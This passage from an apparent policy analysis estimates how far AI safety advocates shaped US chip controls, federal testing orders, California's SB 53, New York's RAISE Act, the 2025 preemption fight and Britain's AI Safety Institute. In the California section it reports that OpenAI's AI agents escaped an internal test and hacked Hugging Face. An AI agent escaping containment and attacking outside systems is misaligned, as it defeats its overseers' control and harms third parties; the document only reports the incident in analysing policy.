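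Even a well-placed official may change few decisions. If an official makes ten recommendations, eight of which the next candidate would also have made, and superiors accept half, the placement changes about one decision. The number may be lower when many similar people are available. If Buchanan had declined, Matheny could have hired another researcher with much the same views. A donor who funds the whole field could have more influence than the sum of these individual differences suggests, because without the field there might be no similar candidate.

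Other donors would also have funded people in some of the posts. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. TechCongress and a scientific association also ran fellowships in Congress. There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money put people near important decisions, but only weak evidence that the Horizon fellows changed any of those decisions.

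### Chip export controls

The restriction on chip exports is the strongest candidate for a decision that one of these officials changed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Semafor, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort. Matheny had left the White House in June 2022, before the rule came out.

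The person who designs a chip rule can affect which chips it covers and how soon it appears, even if the rule would have existed without them. Both parties wanted to slow China's progress in military technology, and the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Chinese companies such as Huawei. According to Pirate Wires, that administration also began the discussions that led to the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

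Later events support the view that the policy did not depend on particular officials. The second Trump administration kept the core restrictions on chip exports to China, though it loosened them for some chips. The chip export rule that the Examiner reports it rescinded was a much broader one from January 2025, which would have limited exports to most of the world. A rule that took effect in November 2026 extended the restrictions to remote access, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

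Anthropic had urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. Its letter is weak evidence that it influenced the new rule, because officials worried about China had their own reasons to close a gap in the controls. There is perhaps a 90% chance that the United States would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China by the end of 2023 without Matheny, Buchanan or CSET. They may well have affected the timing and technical details of those restrictions. Testing that would require drafts of the restrictions and an interview with someone at the Commerce Department who worked on them before Buchanan became involved.

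### Pre-release testing after Mythos

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Anthropic later built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company first released it only to selected organisations, to give them time to prepare. Seventeen months after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed his own order on government testing of frontier models.

Soon afterwards Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, announced that officials were working on an order about the release of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, welcomed the news (MacKenzie, *ARI applauds White House Move to Oversee AI*). ARI may have been pressing officials privately, but its statement welcoming the decision is not evidence that it caused the decision.

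A May draft of the order asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before wider release. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing it because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who objected, according to PPC Land (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Some people in the industry had asked for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), so the cut went 79% of the way from the draft to their request. Here the evidence of industry influence is stronger than a match between a request and the final number, because the change followed a public postponement and a known objection.

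The order's content also fits the explanation that Mythos prompted it. Officials decide which models the order covers by using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety to security since the 2023 order, which had also covered biological weapons and models that might evade human control. Safety advocates worry about all three risks, so the new order would probably have been broader if they had been the main influence on it.

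Officials also acted more forcefully when a particular model alarmed them. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though the testing order was voluntary.

Advocates and researchers could still have contributed by preparing the policy in advance. Before the order, the government's standards agency already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so officials didn't have to invent the idea. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* shows that a conservative group close to the administration supported voluntary testing. That support may have made the policy easier for Trump to accept.

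Without Mythos or a similar shock, there was perhaps a 25% chance that Trump would have signed a testing order by June 2026. With Mythos but without outside safety advocates, the chance was perhaps 90%. The first estimate is based on the administration's lack of interest before Mythos, while advocates were already lobbying for tests. The second is less certain, because officials may have learned how to interpret what Mythos could do from earlier research on dangerous capabilities. The evidence that advocates changed the decision in 2026 is weak.

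They had less success in shaping how the order worked in practice. The administration shared its testing framework with companies but not with the public. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Groups that could not read the framework probably had little influence over its details.

### The September accord and its deadlines

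On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. These commitments resemble what safety advocates had long wanted. Judged by preference attainment alone, the advocates would seem to have had a good deal of influence.

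Published accounts give Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the main role in creating the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at a state dinner the week before, where he sat beside the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Five people told Politico much the same, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped with the text. These sources may have exaggerated Zuckerberg's role to please him, or to make the accord look like an industry scheme. But two news organisations independently confirmed the story, and no rival account gives advocates a part in the drafting.

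Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice a year earlier. Zuckerberg may have become more worried about AI since then, but the accord was also far less demanding than the code. It had no penalties and originally no deadlines, and companies could cite it as a reason to delay a law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text left open whether its steps could later become law.

Public opinion helps explain why Trump wanted a signed accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and mentions bipartisan opposition to data centres. Safety advocates may have added to those fears over the years, but so had the technology itself, and people who oppose data centres often worry about electricity bills or water. Anthropic's Dario Amodei,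 who had called for slower AI development, signed the accord and warned afterwards that the risks were "very real". He may have pressed for stronger terms in private, but the published accounts do not describe him doing so.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company would form a safety team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No public evidence shows who proposed the deadlines. Advocates had complained about voluntary promises, but a task force charged with overseeing an accord without dates would probably have set some even without those complaints.

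The accord and the deadlines are therefore weak evidence of advocates' influence. The chance that their work in 2026 was necessary for the accord is probably below 10%. This estimate would rise if Zuckerberg's draft borrowed its auditing terms from an advocacy group. That would make it more plausible that advocates changed the accord's content, but not that they caused the meeting.

### Bills in Congress

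Bills are better documented because they have sponsors and published texts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, both posted a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* on their websites. The draft refers to "catastrophic risks" from AI models and, according to the Congressional Research Service, would set rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

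A bipartisan draft thus contains a phrase that safety advocates use, but this is only weak evidence that they influenced it. Congressional staff could have copied the phrase from California's 2025 law on frontier models. Safety advocates also aren't the only people who want models tested before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which mainly addresses discrimination, would require evaluations before companies deploy certain systems.

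Neither proposal has become law, and there is not yet enough evidence to grade the advocates' effect on the chances of either.

### After the change of administration

Only some of safety advocates' influence disappeared when friendly officials left in January 2025, which suggests that it did not depend entirely on them. The 2023 order's reporting requirements and compute threshold ended with the order, and the 2026 testing order replaced neither. Pirate Wires looked at what 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI were doing and found most of the prominent ones at universities and think tanks.

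Other policies survived or returned. The House Science Committee (2026) lists advancing AI evaluations as a point of agreement between a bipartisan House report and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. Export controls on chips remained, and government access to models before release returned in 2026.

The policies may have survived the change of administration because the advocates' ideas had spread so widely that new officials adopted them without the advocates' continued involvement. Or the policies may have had enough support that both administrations would have adopted them even if the advocates had done nothing. The first explanation implies that the advocates had much more impact than the second does, but survival alone fits both, so it shouldn't raise the estimate of their impact much.

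Chip controls served the rivalry with China, which both administrations cared about, and the new testing order followed a demonstration of dangerous cyber capabilities. The rules on compute-based reporting and synthetic DNA were closer to the concerns of RAND's researchers, and the new order did not include them. This pattern suggests that friendly officials mattered most for the policies with the fewest other supporters. Placing someone in government is most likely to change decisions about such policies, but a later president is also most likely to reverse those decisions.

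## US state AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed general laws on frontier AI models, while Congress has not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Many technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to stop such laws through preemption, a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

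California bills are better documented than federal executive orders. The legislature publishes dated analyses of each version of a bill and names the outside groups that sponsor it. Sponsors usually help write the bill and find votes for it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first two campaign for AI safety laws, and the third works mainly on economic policy.

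The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked three experts to advise on what to do instead. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill.

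*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which presented the experts' findings, took no position on any bill. It favoured public disclosure by companies, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said these recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that the report barely discussed legal liability.

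Three weeks later Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, and cited the report as his source (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

The two bills had the same author and two of the same sponsors, but SB 53 asked much less of companies:

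| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required specific safeguards before training, including the ability to shut the model down | Developers publish and follow a plan of their own design |
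| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed; developers publish a report on the model, and large ones summarise its risks |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required; developers describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |
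| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies |
| Cloud providers | Had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model | No duty |

Both bills also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers.

Companies won several of these changes late in the process. The July version of SB 53 had required annual audits from 2030, as the report had recommended. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions Wiener had made by September "to address opposition concerns". He dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, leaving only employees whose jobs involve safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of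 Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that critics had wanted stronger safeguards.

In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got part of what it wanted, as the final law lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict.

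How much advocates lost depends on which parts of SB 1047 mattered most. In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), the blogger thezvi argued that the bill's main addition to existing law would be transparency. SB 53 kept much of that, but he had also counted on annual audits to check what companies disclosed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

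### Whether the failed bill led to the later one

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that it made SB 53 possible, and the timing is consistent with that. Newsom commissioned a report when he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener used it to justify SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report. Wiener had already put most of the report's ideas into SB 1047, so it gave him political cover more than new ideas. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested.

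However, disclosure rules may have been coming anyway. Most of the leading companies already published safety policies and had signed the EU's code. New York and Illinois were considering frontier AI bills before the California report came out.

Those other bills are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same safety groups work in several states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before Republicans there introduced AI safety bills. It also found the Utah bill "strikingly similar" to one in Nebraska. The article is hostile to both groups, but anyone can check the lobbying registrations and bill texts. These records are good evidence that the groups helped get bills introduced, but not that they could get them passed. No published record shows anyone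 else preparing such a law in California.

SB 1047 may also have delayed an AI law in California. Its opponents in 2024 focused on legal liability, which a disclosure bill like SB 53 would not have included. If the sponsors had started with such a bill, Newsom might have signed it a year before he signed SB 53.

Without safety advocates, the chance of California having a law like SB 53 by the end of 2025 would have been perhaps 15%. If the same groups had campaigned that year but never proposed SB 1047, it would have been perhaps 40%. The evidence is therefore strong that safety advocates contributed to SB 53, and moderate that the failed SB 1047 was necessary for it.

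Much of safety advocates' impact may have been on timing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, the disclosure law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An incident like this would have made a disclosure law more likely even in a state that had never debated one, so without safety advocates, California might still have had about a 50% chance of having one by December 2026.

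A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The delay was only one year for published safety plans, but two years is more plausible for audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026, though it may not require the same audits as SB 1047 would have.

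The most useful missing evidence is in the governor's office. The 40% estimate should rise to 70% or more if his staff had been planning a disclosure bill before SB 1047 reached them, and fall to about 20% if their messages show that they commissioned the report only to soften the veto.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in that it banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

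Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. Her amendments removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's SB 53. The final definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) and the same phrase about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The earlier version defined the risk differently, so these matches are close to conclusive evidence that the drafters of the amendments copied California's law.

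Companies therefore got rid of the bill's strictest clause and avoided following two very different sets of rules. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then announced their support a month after Hochul signed it. Their support came too late to help the bill pass, but it is consistent with the amendments having met most of their objections.

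Advocates kept some clauses in the RAISE Act that go further than SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have required, and large developers must register with a new state office. Repeat offences can bring fines of $3 million. But the act has no whistleblower protections and exempts universities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

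California's SB 53 probably made it safer for Hochul to sign New York's bill, because another large state had gone first, but also gave her a weaker text to substitute for the legislature's. Advocates who count both laws as wins should subtract whatever New York lost by copying California.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Several people who wrote it had also worked on the California report and had reason to emphasise its influence, but matching text in SB 53 and the New York law supports the claim about New York. SB 53 can explain the New York law's final wording but not why the bill existed, since New York's legislature passed it before Newsom signed SB 53.

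New York would have had perhaps a 35% chance of passing a frontier AI law by the end of 2025 if safety advocates had campaigned only in California, and perhaps a 10% chance if they had campaigned in neither state. There is strong evidence that advocates helped pass New York's law, but only weak evidence that they saved particular clauses. The drafts that Hochul's staff exchanged with Bores would show who insisted on the 72-hour deadline, and whether advocates or companies proposed copying SB 53.

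### The two laws in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California's emergency services office said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This may be because the 2025 amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. For example, a company must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The public learned about the hack from OpenAI and from researchers it chose to give access.

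Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress when he said so, and regulators never had the chance to interpret that bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The new oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*,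 2026), as they are in California, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the shorter deadline makes a difference. Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

### The moratorium of 2025

None of these laws could have worked as planned if Congress had stopped states from enforcing them. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a pause on state AI laws. The House then passed a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of such bills, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. A state that regulated AI could then lose money.

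This satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian but created new opponents. Axios reported that groups quickly warned states they might lose access to the full $42 billion broadband programme, not only $500 million in new money.

On 29 June Cruz made a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed too heavy a burden on AI, and critics argued that Tennessee could still lose its protections for children and artists.

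Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. At about 4:30 on Tuesday morning, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis voted against.

### Why the vote was closer than 99–1

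The lopsided result is weak evidence that the moratorium never had a chance, because senators voted after its supporters had given up, and few politicians want to be on record as supporting an unpopular provision that is about to fail. Cruz said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to the news report *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

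Neil Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, said that Republican leaders arranged the vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the budget bill. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes him calling the result "a really close win" for the other side. The numbers make his account plausible, although supporters of a losing cause often believe they nearly won.

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members who sat with the Democrats. If all 47 opposed the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to reach the 51 votes required to remove it. With only three, the vote would have been tied and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill. Andrews writes that four Republicans, including Blackburn, had spoken out against it from the start. If the other three had voted to remove it and no other senator had changed sides, Blackburn's vote would have determined whether it stayed in the bill.

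The real margin may have been wider. When Blackburn left the deal, one reporter counted three likely Republican opponents, while the conservative activist Mike Davis claimed there were more. Others might have stayed loyal to Cruz if his deal had survived, or joined the opposition even if Blackburn had not. Leaders also needed nearly every Republican vote to pass the budget bill, which gave the opponents extra leverage.

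### Who stopped the moratorium

The proposal had so many opponents that it seems likely to have failed even without any one of them. But if Senator Blackburn's change of mind settled the vote, whoever persuaded her was decisive. We therefore need evidence on both why she left the deal and why several other Republicans already opposed the proposal.

The case for influence on Blackburn is strongest for child-safety groups and artists. She had worked on both issues for years, named "kids, creators and conservatives" as the people at risk, and left the deal after critics attacked the exemptions meant to protect them. She probably already agreed with these groups, so they may have influenced her by quickly showing her what the new wording would do.

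Populist conservatives were also active that Monday. Davis telephoned the broadcaster Steve Bannon in the morning, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, and then urged Bannon's viewers to call their senators. Davis also said that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, but that claim comes from Davis himself, who had reason to exaggerate. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) gives most of the credit to conservatives like these. It quotes Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium and had no reason to flatter the winners. He thought that Republican hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

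Republican state officials made opposition to the moratorium acceptable within the party. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Most had done so before the deal, so their opposition explains the other Republican votes better than it explains Blackburn's reversal.

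Unions and civil-rights groups were less able to change the outcome. CalMatters (2025) lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as members of the coalition. The Teamsters and the NAACP have most influence with Democrats, who were already opposed. The evangelicals may have mattered more, because the votes in doubt were Republican.

Safety advocates helped organise this opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped bring together more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators and collect 25,000 petitions. The Thursday before the vote, it held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers, which was aimed at the right party. But these figures describe ARI's activities, not their effects, and many of the legislators might have signed another group's letter instead. ARI later listed the defeat among its wins in its *Success Stories*,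 which also names its donors.

*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports that hardly anyone in the public debate mentioned catastrophic risks from AI, although its author suspected that such worries mattered in the background. Safety advocates may have deliberately talked about children and artists instead, since members of a coalition can oppose a bill for different reasons. If so, their influence would be harder to detect, because their public advocacy would look the same as that of the groups whose arguments they used.

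The moratorium would perhaps have had an 80% chance of failing without safety advocates, with a reasonable range of 65% to 90%. This estimate takes into account that Marjorie Taylor Greene and others in the House had also threatened to oppose the final bill over the moratorium. There is moderate evidence that safety advocates contributed to the moratorium's defeat, but only weak evidence that they were decisive. The chance that ARI alone was decisive is probably below 10%.

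Two missing records could change these figures. If the Republican leaders' private count of votes on 30 June showed ten opponents, the moratorium would have failed without any particular group, and the estimate should rise to at least 95%. If a list of the people who contacted Blackburn's office that day showed that a safety group supplied the analysis that changed her mind, the estimate should fall to about 50%.

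### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that late in 2025 Republicans looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill, and persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order on the subject while they did so. The attempt failed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credits a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers, much like the one that had formed in the summer. These groups could respond faster the second time because they had already organised once, so their work in July may deserve some credit for the later result.

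Defeating preemption in Congress did not end the threat, because Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. The order did not itself repeal any law, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do that. EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would probably have done so even without safety advocates, since it had also opposed the moratorium in order to protect state consumer laws.

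The administration also pressured individual states. In early 2026 the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he kept defending the bill in public and later won a state senate seat. His victory suggests that a Republican in Utah could defy the White House on AI and still win an election, but it does not show that voters chose him for that reason.

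In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of leading AI companies twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

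This draft is harder to evaluate than the moratorium because it offered something in exchange for preemption. Safety advocates had wanted SB 53 to require regular audits but lost that provision. A federal law with strong audits could reduce severe risks more than the state laws it suspended. Blocking such a law would then leave those risks higher, even if safety advocates counted it as a win.

Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026. There is perhaps a 90% chance that it would still have passed none if safety advocates had stayed out of every attempt after July 2025, because most bills fail and preemption had many other opponents. The evidence that safety advocates changed the outcome of these later attempts is weak. The best test would be congressional negotiators' drafts and vote counts from the defence bill, particularly if they showed whether Republican leaders dropped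 preemption because of the coalition or because they could not agree on a text.

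## The UK AI Safety Institute, the summits and company pledges

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without passing a law. Ministers made the decision in private, so there are no votes or bill analyses to study, as there are in California. People have credited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, the heads of three AI companies, the investor Ian Hogarth and several others with creating the institute. The dates of the government's announcements rule out some of the simpler explanations.

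### Two decisions in 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models in a review of foreign and defence policy |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| 13 April | Hogarth warns in the *Financial Times* of a race towards "God-like" AI |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
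| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| 26 October | Sunak says the taskforce will become a permanent institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and the institute opens |

When ministers announced the taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they promised pilots in public services within six months and talked about productivity and national capability. They also called safety and reliability a priority, mainly to give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI, but did not mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. Eight weeks later, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety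 research before the summit as a key focus, and the leading companies had promised early or priority access to their models.

Ministers therefore made two decisions. By mid-March they had decided to set up a taskforce, and between late April and mid-June they shifted its focus to the risks of frontier models.

### What the dates rule out

The best-known story traces the institute to the meeting of 24 May. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives this account and quotes Sunak's recollection that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. The story fails a hoop test as an explanation of why Britain had such a body at all, because the taskforce already existed and was funded. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement from that day, records that the three executives agreed to work with it.

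The meeting could still explain the turn towards testing, but Sunak was probably worried about the risks before it. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself, and that he got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test models before release. On this account, the meeting gave Britain access to the models but did not prompt Sunak's concern about them.

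TIME's account also has a problem with dates. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That describes the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, in which case the statement may have influenced him before it was public. Or the two people may have merged two memories, and the statement played no part in the meeting. Sunak's briefing papers for that day would probably show which happened.

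Neither the pause letter nor Hogarth's article can explain the creation of the taskforce, because both came after the government had announced it. Hogarth's article appeared shortly before a Cabinet discussion of AI and 11 days before the £100 million award, so it could have affected either, though governments seldom find £100 million that quickly. The article more plausibly helped Hogarth become chair. Sunak had already announced a summit on AI safety when Hogarth was appointed, so the appointment looks more like a result of the new focus on safety than its cause.

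The statement on extinction passes a hoop test as a cause of the summit, because it came eight days before Sunak announced the event. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as in "a state of panic". Eight days is a short time to conceive a summit, though, and TIME reports that Sunak had already invited the company heads to it on 24 May, before the statement was published. On 12 June he told a conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" and gave this as the reason for Britain to lead on safety. He would have quoted the warnings even if he had decided on the summit for other reasons, so the speech is only moderate evidence that they contributed.

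Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, fits the dates better. The government named him in April as an adviser on developing the taskforce, and TIME credited him in 2024 with helping to design it in spring 2023. It is unclear whether he was involved before the March announcement. Civil servants must have been involved, since they draft such reviews, but they rarely claim credit in public.

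Some observers thought Sunak wanted a legacy, including Gill (2023), who wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort put into the summit suggested a prime minister with "one eye on his legacy". An earlier article from the same think tank, the Institute for Government, took Sunak at his word that he thought the subject mattered, because the summit would win few votes. He could have had both motives. A wish for a legacy would explain why he wanted Britain to lead on some part of AI, but it explains less well why he chose safety. He did have few other options, though, because the EU was already writing the main law and the United States had most of the companies.

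ChatGPT was released before all of these events. Ministers called its release a "Sputnik moment" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The release probably strengthened every other cause of these events, for example by getting more people to listen to researchers who had been giving the same warnings for years.

### What Britain would have done anyway

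Even without safety advocates, Britain would have had about a 95% chance of setting up some new public body for advanced AI by the end of 2023. The government announced the taskforce before the pause letter and justified it mostly by growth and national capability. Britain also had some experience to build on. The Alan Turing Institute, its national centre for AI research, had worked closely with the Council of Europe since 2020, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

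It is much less certain that this body would have tested frontier models for severe risks. Safety researchers supplied much of the expertise. Byline Times (2023) raised a possible conflict of interest involving Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy and was part of the taskforce while his own research centre was a partner for the summit. These ties are also evidence that people from the safety movement could shape the work.

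Hogarth's contribution is easier to identify after his appointment than before it. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that Hogarth had built the advisory board, and that this was how the government got to know the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Mian had reason to speak well of a colleague, but the claim is specific and others could check it. A chair from another part of the technology industry might have spent more of the money on public services.

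The security services had their own reasons to want testing, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board. Clifford told the same MPs that companies lacked the knowledge to test properly for the worst cyber and biological threats. That argument does not depend on any belief about AI escaping human control.

Without safety advocates and researchers, Britain would have had perhaps a 40% chance of testing frontier models for severe risks by the end of 2023. That chance rises to perhaps 80% by December 2026, because Anthropic's Mythos and the recent cyberattacks would have alarmed any government. The expected gain was therefore mostly an earlier start, but this had practical value. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in 2026, the institute was the only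 body outside the United States to get early access. A body founded in response to Mythos could not have published findings within six days of the announcement, as The Star reports the institute did.

There is strong evidence that safety researchers contributed to the institute's focus and moderate evidence that they were collectively decisive. The chance that any one outside group was decisive is probably below 10%. The 40% estimate should rise to 70% or more if the March 2023 plans for the taskforce already included tests for weapons risks, and fall to about 20% if they covered only buying and building AI for public services.

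### Copies abroad

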